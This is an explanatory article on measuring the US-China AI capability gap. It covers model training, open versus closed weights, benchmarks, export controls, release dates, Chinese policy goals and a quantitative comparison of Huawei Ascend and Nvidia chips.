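# Measuring the AI capability gap between the US and China, and what counts as replicating frontier AI

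## Frontier models, chips and the two countries' AI companies

The AI capability gap between the United States and China is the difference between what the best AI models built in each country can do. People usually state it in months, but also in points on a test or places on a ranking. Nearly all of these models are large language models, like the ones behind ChatGPT, which take in text (and now usually images) and produce text, computer code or commands to other software. The most capable models at a given date make up the frontier. American companies have led so far. Most observers think Chinese companies have come much closer since early 2025, to within "just a few months" according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026).

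Any statement about the gap needs a date, because a model can fall in the rankings without getting worse. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, ranked third in the world in July 2026 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. By mid-September it ranked ninth, behind newer American releases, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

### Making a frontier model

A language model is a long list of numbers (its parameters, or weights) and a procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a developer starts with random weights, feeds the model text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has it predict each next token. After every batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts each weight slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, pretrained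 its Kimi K2 family on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to TestingCatalog's *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K2 Thinking*.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is $C \approx 6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters used on each token and $D$ is the number of tokens. The factor of 6 arises because predicting each token takes about two operations per parameter and working out the correction takes about four. For Kimi K2, which uses 32 billion parameters on each token, the rule gives roughly $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. An AI chip that peaks at $10^{15}$ operations a second, and in practice sustains perhaps 40% of that, would need well over two centuries to do this. Ten thousand of them wired together would need about nine days. This counts only the final training run, and developers also use a lot of compute on earlier experiments.

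Better algorithms get more ability out of each operation. Most large Chinese models, for example, use a "mixture of experts", which splits much of the network into many small parts and sends each token through only a few. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI hardware, lists 896 such experts for Kimi K3, of which 16 handle any given token alongside two that handle every token. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has about 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion (under 4%) at a time. Data matters too. Developers filter web pages, books and code, and add text written by other models, sometimes a rival's, a practice called distillation.

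The next stage is post-training, much of which is now reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the steps behind the good attempts more likely. Two of the Chinese releases of 2026 improved mostly or wholly through this stage. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more post-training compute, spread over hundreds of kinds of task, and reports a rise from 55.95% to 61.2% on the company's own test of long coding jobs. Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training. So a new version does not always involve a new pretraining run, and a developer can release a noticeably better model two or three months after the last one.

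Chips also matter after a model is trained, because generating each answer, which engineers call inference, takes compute. Inference now takes a lot of compute because recent models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they reply.

### Open and closed models

A finished model is a file of weights. Most leading Chinese developers publish this file, so anyone can download these open-weight models, run them on their own machines and train them further. American developers mostly keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access, although Meta and OpenAI have both published the weights of some models.

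Kimi K3.1 Pro can be downloaded, but running it takes many chips. Its weights fill about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte per parameter, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Nvidia's H100, for years the standard AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding even the compressed version takes 18 of them. Under the licence, a firm that sells K3.1 Pro to others as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, Metro Libre reported. "Open-weight" is also narrower than "open source", because developers generally don't release the training data.

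The developer of a closed model keeps control of it after release and can suspend it for everyone, which is impossible once others have downloaded a model's weights. The American company Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 themselves, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until 1 July (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

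### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, a model works on tasks through a computer's command line, and automatic tests check whether it completed them. Moonshot AI reports scores of 65.7% for its Kimi K3.1 Pro, 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Such a figure depends on how the model was tested. The tester chooses how long the model may reason, which tools it gets and whether its safeguards are on. The comparison in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* mostly uses each model's highest effort setting, but on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0 it compares Fable 5.2 at "Xhigh" effort (49.1%) with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort (41.1%). That may be reasonable, but a reader who quotes only the two percentages leaves out the difference in effort. Other benchmarks have no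 answer key. People or models compare two outputs and pick the better one, and a formula like the one used for chess ratings turns the picks into a ranking.

### The companies

OpenAI (which makes the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) build the strongest American models. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, compete with them. The Chinese companies that come up often are Moonshot AI (Kimi), DeepSeek, Z.ai (GLM) and the e-commerce group Alibaba (Qwen). ByteDance, Tencent, MiniMax and Xiaomi also build large models.

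Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that train frontier models. AMD sells rival chips, and Google and Amazon design their own. These companies mostly rely on TSMC in Taiwan to make their chips, and TSMC depends on machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Huawei, with its Ascend line, is China's leading designer of AI chips. Cambricon and Moore Threads are smaller designers, and SMIC is the main Chinese manufacturer. Huawei announced that its Ascend systems could run Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day the weights came out, according to IT之家's *华为宣布昇腾 0 Day 支持 Kimi K3.1 Pro 推理部署，2.8 万亿级 MoE 模型能力再进阶* (2026), and Moore Threads made a similar announcement two days later, covered in IT之家's *Day-0 支持*. Both announcements concern inference, so they don't show whether the chips can train a model of that size, which is harder for a chip and its software.

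### Export controls

Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has required licences to sell China AI chips above set performance limits, and it restricts sales of the machines that make such chips. The Netherlands and Japan limit what their own toolmakers may sell. Washington has changed its limits several times, sometimes tightening and sometimes loosening them. Chinese firms have still obtained computing power in several ways. They bought some chips before the US restricted them. Nvidia designed its H800 chip to fit under the 2022 limits, and the US did not restrict it until October 2023. DeepSeek trained the base model of its R1 on about two thousand H800s. Chinese firms bought other chips with US permission, such as the weaker H20, which Washington blocked for a few months in 2025 and then allowed again. In December 2025 President Trump said that the US would also license the stronger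 H200 for approved Chinese customers. Some firms rent restricted chips in data centres outside China, many of them in Southeast Asia, which Washington has tried to stop. Traders have also smuggled chips into China, and US prosecutors have brought several cases over Nvidia chips sent through third countries under false papers.

### Releases from o1 to GPT-6.2 Astra

Open-weight models often have two dates, because their makers tend to sell access first and publish the file later.

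- 12 September 2024: OpenAI previewed o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The full version followed on 5 December.
- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model. Its low cost upset stock markets around the world.
- 7 April 2026: Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected partners.
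- April 2026: DeepSeek previewed V4, the family to which V4 Pro belongs, as ABC News reported.
- 9 June 2026: Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first model of the Mythos class for the general public, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. The suspension began three days later.
- 13 June 2026: Z.ai opened GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers. It published the weights on 16 June, by the dates in LabIndex's *GLM-5.2*.
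- 16 July 2026: Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which it described as competitive with Fable 5, according to Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*. The weights followed on 27 July.
- 14 August 2026: Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, the date given in SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026). It held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing.
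- 23 October 2026 (already the 24th in Beijing): Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro. It published the weights on 4 November.
- 9 November 2026: Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.
- 10 November 2026: Google made Gemini 4 Carbon generally available, as announced by Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*. The company had unveiled it on 28 October.
- 17 November 2026: OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*.

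The last three entries are the leading American models that outsiders could use in early December 2026.

### Why people ask about the gap

Much of the interest in the gap comes from the argument over export controls, where both sides cite it. Supporters of the controls take the remaining American lead as a sign that compute matters and that the restrictions are working. Opponents point out that the lead has shrunk while the restrictions have been in force. The technology specialist Alvin Graylin told DW that chip curbs had forced Chinese labs to be "more creative and efficient". The size of the gap can't settle the argument by itself, because nobody can observe how large the gap would be without the controls.

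The size of the gap also matters in arguments about regulation within the US. If China is close behind, American companies can argue that any rule that slows them would give China the lead, whereas a large gap would leave time to test models before release. But a small gap can also lead a government to intervene. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW to expect more hostility to Chinese AI as Washington reconsiders its "laissez-faire" approach.

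People who defend computer systems have a more practical reason to ask about the gap. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to partners because it is good at finding security flaws. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the programmer Willison (2026) noted that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and thought the restriction necessary to give the software industry time to prepare. How much time the industry has depends on how soon somebody else has a model that is as good at this, and especially on how soon such a model is free to download. The Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned in April that dangerous frontier AI was months away, not years, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*.

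Chinese developers have also started to treat this as their problem. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai found that the model's hacking ability grew faster than expected as it scaled up post-training, so it tested the model with security partners before publishing the weights. Moonshot went further and removed cybersecurity material from the training of K3.1 Pro. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the published model scores 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without that precaution, according to Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills*. The precaution covers only one company's model, and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scores 85.7% on the same test in the benchmark table that IT之家 printed.

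## What a rival may be trying to match

People use the phrase "caught up" for at least four goals: making chips as good as a particular firm's, building models as capable as the best ones, supplying AI cheaply to very large numbers of users, and putting AI to work across the economy and the armed forces. Whether China has caught up can therefore depend on who is asking. A security team wants to know when a Chinese model will be able to find the software flaws that Mythos Preview finds, and has little reason to care which chips its developer used. An official who enforces export controls cares a great deal about the chips.

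Confusing these goals affects policy. Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research group GovAI, notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have put Chinese models behind American ones throughout the past year. People still keep saying that China is catching up or even winning, which Qian attributes to their counting other things as part of the race, such as China's engineers, its electricity and its use of AI in industry. Electricity helps a country train models, and industrial use comes after training, but neither measures how capable the models are.

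### Four goals and how to check them

Chip parity with Nvidia would mean that a Chinese company makes a chip that performs as well as a named Nvidia product, in similar numbers, with software that developers can use without much trouble. One could check this by giving a developer equal numbers of the two chips to see whether it can train the same model on each in about the same time and at about the same cost, and then comparing how many each company ships in a year.

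Estimates of how close China is to chip parity depend heavily on the comparison. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution think tank, told a US House committee that Chinese chips took 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025. Huawei made about half of those sales. Nvidia had held 90% or more of that market before 2023. But Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy essay on competition with China, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Huawei can gain customers in China while falling further behind worldwide, because Nvidia sells most of its chips elsewhere and export controls keep its best ones out of China. Chip parity also does not measure Chinese models at all.

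China would have model parity with the US on a given date if its best model did as well as the best American one across a broad range of held-out benchmarks (tests whose tasks are not public, so developers can't train on them). Parity in this sense doesn't depend on what the model costs to run or how it was developed. The developer could have used Chinese chips, rented foreign ones or trained on a rival's outputs.

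If a rival is trying to match cheap supply, the comparison should use the price of a finished job at a fixed quality, such as a coding task that passes its tests, and the number of such jobs each country's firms can complete in a day. Price per token would mislead, because a weaker model may need more tokens or more attempts. The price should also cover the supplier's costs, or the comparison will mostly measure subsidies.

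Most of the available evidence on supply is about popularity. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, reported that Chinese firms made five of the six most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among models. Chan says that Chinese models have also passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, but that American companies earn far more from theirs. Downloads are an odd measure of supply, though, because whoever downloads a model provides the chips to run it. A country short of chips can have users around the world and still be unable to serve many of them itself. A country could also dominate the market for cheap, second-tier models without having any at the frontier.

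Adoption is the hardest of the four to define. A workable condition would combine the share of firms above some size that use AI every week for a specified job with a measured change in their costs or output. Official Chinese figures from the start of December 2026 show why the definition matters. The country's planning agency put the "penetration rate" of AI in key industries above 80%, according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026). The industry ministry said over 30% of large industrial firms use AI, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай*. The two bodies probably counted different things. An industry could count as "penetrated" because many of its firms have tried a chatbot in one department.

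There are no comparable percentages for the armed forces. Janes, the defence publisher, reports that China's latest Five-Year Plan gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI and autonomous systems. Anthropic points out that the Chinese military already buys commercial models and has used DeepSeek's to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Purchases show interest, but a test of military adoption would have to count the units that use the system routinely and measure whether they fight better with it, which outsiders can rarely do. Adoption measures, civilian or military, also don't show who built the models, so a country could reach 90% using another country's.

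### What the Chinese government wants

In the same testimony, given in April 2026, Chan said that "the goal of Chinese policymakers is not to achieve AGI", or artificial general intelligence, which is usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Many Americans assume that China is racing towards AGI, but in Chan's view its policymakers want a general-purpose technology that will improve manufacturing, health care, science and government services. They are also trying to build nearly all of the chip supply chain at home.

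Chan cites both programmes and spending as evidence. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. The spending seems to me the weaker evidence, because export controls and less access to capital may keep Chinese companies' investment well below what officials would like.

The programmes are better evidence because the government writes them. The main one is "AI Plus", an existing initiative for which China's cabinet, the State Council, issued new guidelines in August 2025. The guidelines, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, set adoption targets of above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030.

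Those percentages refer to "smart terminal devices", such as AI phones and computers, and to AI agents. VandeHei's interpretation that China means to integrate AI across 90% of the economy is therefore too strong. If nearly everyone carried a phone with an AI assistant, China could make substantial progress towards the target with little change in its factories. The document also calls for research on model architectures, better AI chips and very large computing clusters, but sets no numerical targets for them.

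The Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030, adopted in March 2026, complicates Chan's claim because it includes AGI among the government's goals. A passage on algorithms ends with "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", in Euclera's English translation. *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), from the official news agency Xinhua, used the full term "artificial general intelligence" for the draft. But AGI gets only half a sentence, after AI agents, robots and swarms, with no deadline or budget, while AI Plus gets a chapter. The government promises "unconventional measures" for integrated circuits and several other technologies, but only feasibility studies for very large computing clusters. Chan seems right about the priorities, but a little too absolute about AGI.

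Guidelines issued in October 2026 point the same way. China's Communist Party and cabinet called for breakthroughs in AI theory and more computing power, but also warned against bubbles and said they would hold officials responsible for major losses from blind investment, according to The Business Times' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* (2026). An all-out sprint to AGI would require a lot of speculative spending, which few officials will want to approve under that rule.

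Published plans are limited evidence. Qian warns against mistaking China's stated ambitions for achievements, and a government can also run a programme that it doesn't publish. Beijing's choices when two goals conflict are more informative. After Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200, Beijing limited imports of the chip to protect its own chip industry, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, also by Chan. Chinese developers were short of compute at the time. A government that put model parity first would probably have let them buy as many H200s as they could get.

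That decision favoured self-sufficiency, which is easy to confuse with chip parity. A country is self-sufficient if it makes all the chips it needs, even if they are worse than Nvidia's and use more electricity.

### What the companies want

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in 2026 that AGI came before profit, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. Liang also called computing power the biggest constraint and hoped to buy chips at a reasonable price rather than make them. According to an unconfirmed transcript, The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, DeepSeek wants each model to be useful to DeepSeek first, so that it can build the next one faster, and Liang considers this the quickest route to AGI.

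DeepSeek once cut a price to a quarter of its earlier level, and Liang attributed the company's low costs to better model design, according to 金融界's *梁文锋4小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026). The same savings let DeepSeek train larger models on limited compute. For DeepSeek, then, efficiency is a way to build more capable models, whereas cheap computing under AI Plus is meant to attract more users.

DeepSeek still has a financial link to the state. Fortune (2026) reported that a national AI investment fund took part in the company's first fundraising. That is compatible with Liang's remark in the transcript that "the government won't give me a single cent", because an investment is not a grant. The stake also doesn't prove that Beijing wants AGI, since a state investor might only want cheap, capable models for Chinese industry.

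Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has similar ambitions. In ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, its chief executive, Zhang Peng, describes building a "brain", giving it hands and feet, and letting it learn from what happens when it acts. The article criticises Western observers for treating DeepSeek as the only Chinese lab that aims at AGI. Chan's position on the companies has varied a little. The Brookings essay describes AGI as less discussed among Chinese companies, with Liang and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions. But *Does China care about AGI?*, which Chan wrote shortly before, describes Chinese tech leaders and researchers as talking about it openly. The claim about policymakers is better supported than the one about the industry.

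Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as competitive with Anthropic's Fable 5, which suggests that it is seeking model parity, whatever it thinks about AGI. Huawei most directly pursues chip parity, and Chan also credits it with coordinating China's chip factories and equipment makers. Its interests can conflict with those of the model developers, because limits on Nvidia imports bring Huawei customers but leave a company like DeepSeek with fewer chips to choose from.

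The government and the developers may also come to disagree over open weights. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Chinese lab leaders reported no official pressure to close their models, even as Beijing was reportedly considering export restrictions on the most advanced ones. Such restrictions would reduce China's supply of cheap models to the world in order to keep capability at home.

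### Anthropic's ranking of the goals

Anthropic's essay divides the competition into four "fronts": model intelligence, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and resilience, meaning political stability while AI changes the economy. Anthropic treats compute as an input to all four, so chips are not a separate front. It ranks intelligence first because it expects the most capable models to bring the largest military and commercial changes.

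The essay then describes two versions of 2028. In one, Washington has tightened export controls and curbed distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China gets the abilities of a 2028 American release only in 2029 or 2030. In the other, Washington has left the loopholes open and Chinese models are a few months behind, but China still gains the advantage by adopting AI faster at home and selling cheap, "good enough" AI abroad. So Anthropic, too, thinks a country can gain a great deal without matching its rival's models. The essay offers both scenarios as illustrations and gives no probabilities, and Anthropic would benefit commercially from policies that hold back its Chinese competitors.

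Chan ranks the goals differently, and expects the long-run winner to be whoever best turns AI into broad economic and social gains. Much of the disagreement depends on whether AI will soon speed up AI research. If it does, a small lead in models could grow quickly and spread to everything else, and adoption targets for 2030 would look like a distraction. If it doesn't, a few months' lead matters much less than what people do with the models. Liang's view on this question is closer to Anthropic's than to that of AI Plus.

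Anthropic also says the Chinese Communist Party is highly motivated to make China the leading AI power, and cites the tens of billions of dollars Beijing has put into AI and semiconductors. That spending would make sense under any of the four goals, so it can't show which one Beijing puts first.

### Two imaginary countries

Whether a country has caught up depends on whether the goal is to match frontier models or to develop AI without foreign chips. For example, Country A might have models level with the frontier but have trained them on rented foreign chips, while Country B makes all its own chips but has models that are two years behind.

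| Goal | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Chip parity | No | Only if its chips equal the named product |
| Model parity | Yes, at this date | No |
| Cheap supply | Depends on the rent and on how many chips it can get | Possible, for jobs an older model can do |
| Adoption | Unknown | Unknown |

Country B could make all its own chips and still lack chip parity, because those chips might be slow and expensive. How much its two-year lag matters depends on the task. In December 2026, a model two years behind would be roughly equivalent to OpenAI's o1, which could sort customer complaints well but would be a poor choice for finding flaws in an operating system. If B's firms and ministries used such models everywhere while A sold most of its output abroad, B could be ahead on adoption.

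Country A's weakness is that it rents computing power from foreign providers. If they cut off access, it could still run its finished models on whatever chips it had at home, but it couldn't train new ones at the same scale. If that lasted two years while the frontier kept advancing, A would end up where B is now, but without B's chip factories. A is the bigger concern for anyone focused on this year's cyberattacks, though someone focused on the next decade might reasonably worry more about B.

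China has a growing chip industry, but Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, according to a Financial Times report cited in an Anthropic essay. US export law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. The House of Representatives voted 369–22 in January 2026 to extend the law to remote use, but the Senate had not passed the bill when Anthropic published the essay in May.

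### From worse chips to worse models

A common argument goes straight from chips to models:

1. China cannot make chips like Nvidia's.
2. Frontier models need such chips.
3. So China cannot match frontier models.

The claim about what China can make is well supported for now. Chinese manufacturers can't buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest chip patterns, and Chan expects individual Chinese chips to stay behind Nvidia's for the foreseeable future. Mass production of a Chinese chip equal to Nvidia's would refute the claim. But the example of Country A shows that the conclusion can be false even if the claim is true. The conclusion depends on an unstated premise, that developers can use only the chips their own country makes.

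That premise is currently false, because Chinese firms buy, rent and smuggle American chips. As Anthropic notes, US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Anthropic's proposals on smuggling and foreign data centres are, in effect, an attempt to make the premise true.

If the attempt succeeded, the argument would depend entirely on the claim that frontier models need such chips. This might mean that each chip has to be as good as Nvidia's, which is doubtful because Huawei gets strong performance by connecting hundreds of weaker chips, though this uses more electricity. The claim is more plausible if it means that frontier models need more total compute than China can get from the chips it makes. Liang's complaint about computing power supports this, although he made it at a meeting with people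 who could pay for more.

The main objection is that better algorithms can make up for missing compute. Anthropic replies that better algorithms multiply the effect of compute but can't replace it, and that finding them takes many experiments, which also need chips. Chan points out that Chinese labs have stayed close behind anyway, and credits efficiency along with smuggling, rented compute and distillation. Because all of these happened together, it is still unclear how close efficiency alone would have brought them.

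A model would clearly refute the claim if a company trained it entirely on Chinese-made chips, without a rival's outputs, and it equalled the best model of the same date on held-out benchmarks. Weaker evidence against the claim would be developers repeatedly matching the frontier with a small fraction of the leader's compute.

Even if the claim is correct, it supports at most the conclusion that China can't match the frontier at the same date, which is narrower than the conclusion people usually draw. As algorithms improve, a given ability takes less compute to reach, so chips that can't produce a frontier model today may later produce a model as capable as today's frontier models. The claim also has no bearing on whether Chinese firms can sell older abilities cheaply or put them to use.

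A narrow gap in models also doesn't show that the gap in chips is narrow. After Moonshot and Alibaba released new models in July 2026, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". That would show that Chinese chips had nearly caught up too only if the companies had trained the models on Chinese chips.

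## Matching a particular firm's chips

Whether a Huawei chip matches an Nvidia chip depends on what one compares. Huawei's most powerful AI chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI hardware and models, concludes from this that Huawei's chips are four years behind. But one version of the Ascend 950, the 950DT, has more memory than the H100 and can read it slightly faster.

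### The parts of chip parity

People usually start with arithmetic speed, measured in petaflops (one petaflop is $10^{15}$ operations a second). The figure means little without the precision, which is the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. Using fewer bits makes the arithmetic faster but less exact. Developers mostly train models at 16 or 8 bits and can often run finished ones at 4. The 950DT reaches about 2 petaflops at 4 bits, 1 at 8 bits and 0.55 at 16 bits, according to *Ascend 910*, a reference page on Huawei's chips. At 16 bits, it is slower than its 2025 predecessor, the Ascend 910C, which reaches 0.78 petaflops.

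Memory has a size and a bandwidth, which is how much data the chip can read from it each second. To generate an answer, a chip has to read the model's weights repeatedly, so bandwidth often limits speed more than arithmetic does. Leading AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory placed right beside the processor. The speed of the links between chips also matters, because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, and a chip does no useful work while it waits for another's results. Energy per operation determines how much computing a data centre gets from its power supply.

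A company also has to make the chips in quantity. Yield, the share of pieces on a silicon wafer that work, is $Y = e^{-DA}$ in the simplest model, where $D$ is the density of defects and $A$ is the area of each piece, so large pieces fail far more often. In Epoch AI's example, a factory that gets a 70% yield on a phone processor of 137 mm² would get only 12% on a piece of 800 mm². Each 910C contains two processor pieces of about 665 mm², and Huawei shrank them to about 400 mm² for the 950. At the example's defect density, the smaller size would raise the yield from about 18% to 35% and give more than three times as many working pieces per wafer. This gain is probably why Huawei accepted slower 16-bit arithmetic.

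Software is the hardest part to quantify. Developers of frontier models have spent years helping to correct Nvidia's programming tools, CUDA, while Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. Software can make a large difference to performance even on identical hardware. Epoch AI cites tests in which an Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another.

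### Designing, fabricating and making the machines

A chip could equal Nvidia's in all these respects and still depend on foreign suppliers. Designing a chip, fabricating it and making the lithography machines that print its circuits are separate achievements, and China has got furthest with design. Huawei designs its Ascend chips itself, but analysts who took apart a 910C found processor parts from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* noted that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC could also make the processor, but that TSMC had supplied most of the wafers. Huawei got about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo, despite US export controls.

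For the 950, Huawei relies much more on SMIC, whose best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC has to use older ones with a longer wavelength of light, which can't print the finest patterns in one go. It splits each pattern across several exposures instead. This takes longer and costs more, and every extra exposure is another chance to misalign the layers. Epoch AI expects that China won't have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030, and that SMIC will stay roughly at the "5-nanometre" generation until then. (TSMC began mass production at that generation in 2020.)

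Nvidia would fail a strict test of independence too, because TSMC makes its chips with Dutch machines. The difference is that Nvidia's suppliers are willing and allowed to serve it.

### The Ascend 950DT beside Nvidia's chips

US export rules combine a chip's speed and precision into one number, total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The table uses each chip's highest TPP.

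| Chip | First shipped | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Due in late 2026 | 8,800 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 15,800 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 15,800 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 54,000 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s |
| Nvidia Rubin | Second half of 2026 | 140,000 | 288 GB | Up to 22 TB/s |

By this measure the B300 is about six times as fast as the 950DT, and Rubin about 16 times. The gap in memory bandwidth is much smaller.

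The H200 is close to the best chip that the US government will consider licensing for China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 TB/s. Sales to China of any such chip may not exceed half of what its maker ships to American customers. So Nvidia could sell China, with a license, a chip that does nearly twice as much arithmetic as Huawei's best.

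In practice the trade has stopped. Nvidia announced on 17 November 2026 that it no longer ships the H200 and related chips to China, but gave no reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of them there in the previous quarter. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, according to a Reuters report repeated in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Together, those chips have about two-thirds of the computing power of all the chips Huawei will produce in 2026.

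### Total output in 2026

A company's total output can be estimated by multiplying the number of chips of each type by that type's speed relative to an H100, then adding the results. Epoch AI's median estimate for Huawei in 2026 is 750,000 of the 950PR (a version of the 950 with slower memory), 320,000 of the 950DT and 430,000 of the older 910C. A 950 does 1 petaflop at 8 bits and an H100 does 1.979, so each 950 counts as 0.505 of an H100. The 910C has no 8-bit mode, so it is compared at 16 bits. It does 0.78 petaflops and the H100 does 0.989, so each 910C counts as 0.79 of an H100.

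$$(750{,}000 + 320{,}000) \times 0.505 + 430{,}000 \times 0.79 \approx 880{,}000$$

Nvidia will ship about 5.9 million chips in 2026, each worth nearly four H100s on average, for a total of 23 million H100 equivalents. Huawei's output is just under 4% of that, or about 6% at the most favourable end of Epoch AI's range. The estimate for Huawei may be too high. Its white paper, which *Ascend 910* summarises, lists the 950PR at 0.80 or 0.92 petaflops, depending on the version. Those figures would lower Huawei's total to between 810,000 and 850,000 H100 equivalents.

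All the 910Cs and 80,000 of the 950DTs use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled before the export controls of December 2024 or that smugglers brought in. These chips account for about 43% of the year's compute, which is more than their share of the units. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figure highly speculative, but it has better evidence on the stockpile, which it expects to run out in 2026.

### Many weaker chips in place of one strong one

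Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. It said in 2025 that it aims to meet China's demand with very large systems made from whatever manufacturing processes are "practically available to the Chinese mainland". The first of these systems, the CloudMatrix 384, links 384 of Huawei's 910C chips. Nvidia's rival product at the time, the GB200 NVL72, links 72 B200 chips, each of which does up to 2.5 petaflops at 16 bits.

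$$384 \times 0.78 \approx 300 \text{ petaflops} \qquad 72 \times 2.5 = 180 \text{ petaflops}$$

Huawei's CloudMatrix cluster is about 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's GB200 system but uses about four times the power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. To match the speed of Nvidia's system, Huawei's would need only 231 of its chips, or about 3.2 for each Nvidia chip. If power use falls in proportion to the number of chips, this smaller system would use 2.4 times as much electricity as Nvidia's for the same arithmetic. China has enough electricity to supply the difference.

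Matching one Nvidia chip now takes more Huawei chips than it did before. A Rubin chip does 35 petaflops at 4 bits, so matching one takes more than 17 of the 950DT. Huawei's new Atlas 950 SuperPoD connects up to 8,192 of them and can do about as much arithmetic as 470 Rubin chips, or six and a half Nvidia racks. All the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would fill 39 such systems. Nvidia says Rubin delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as the generation before it, so the gap in electricity use has probably grown too.

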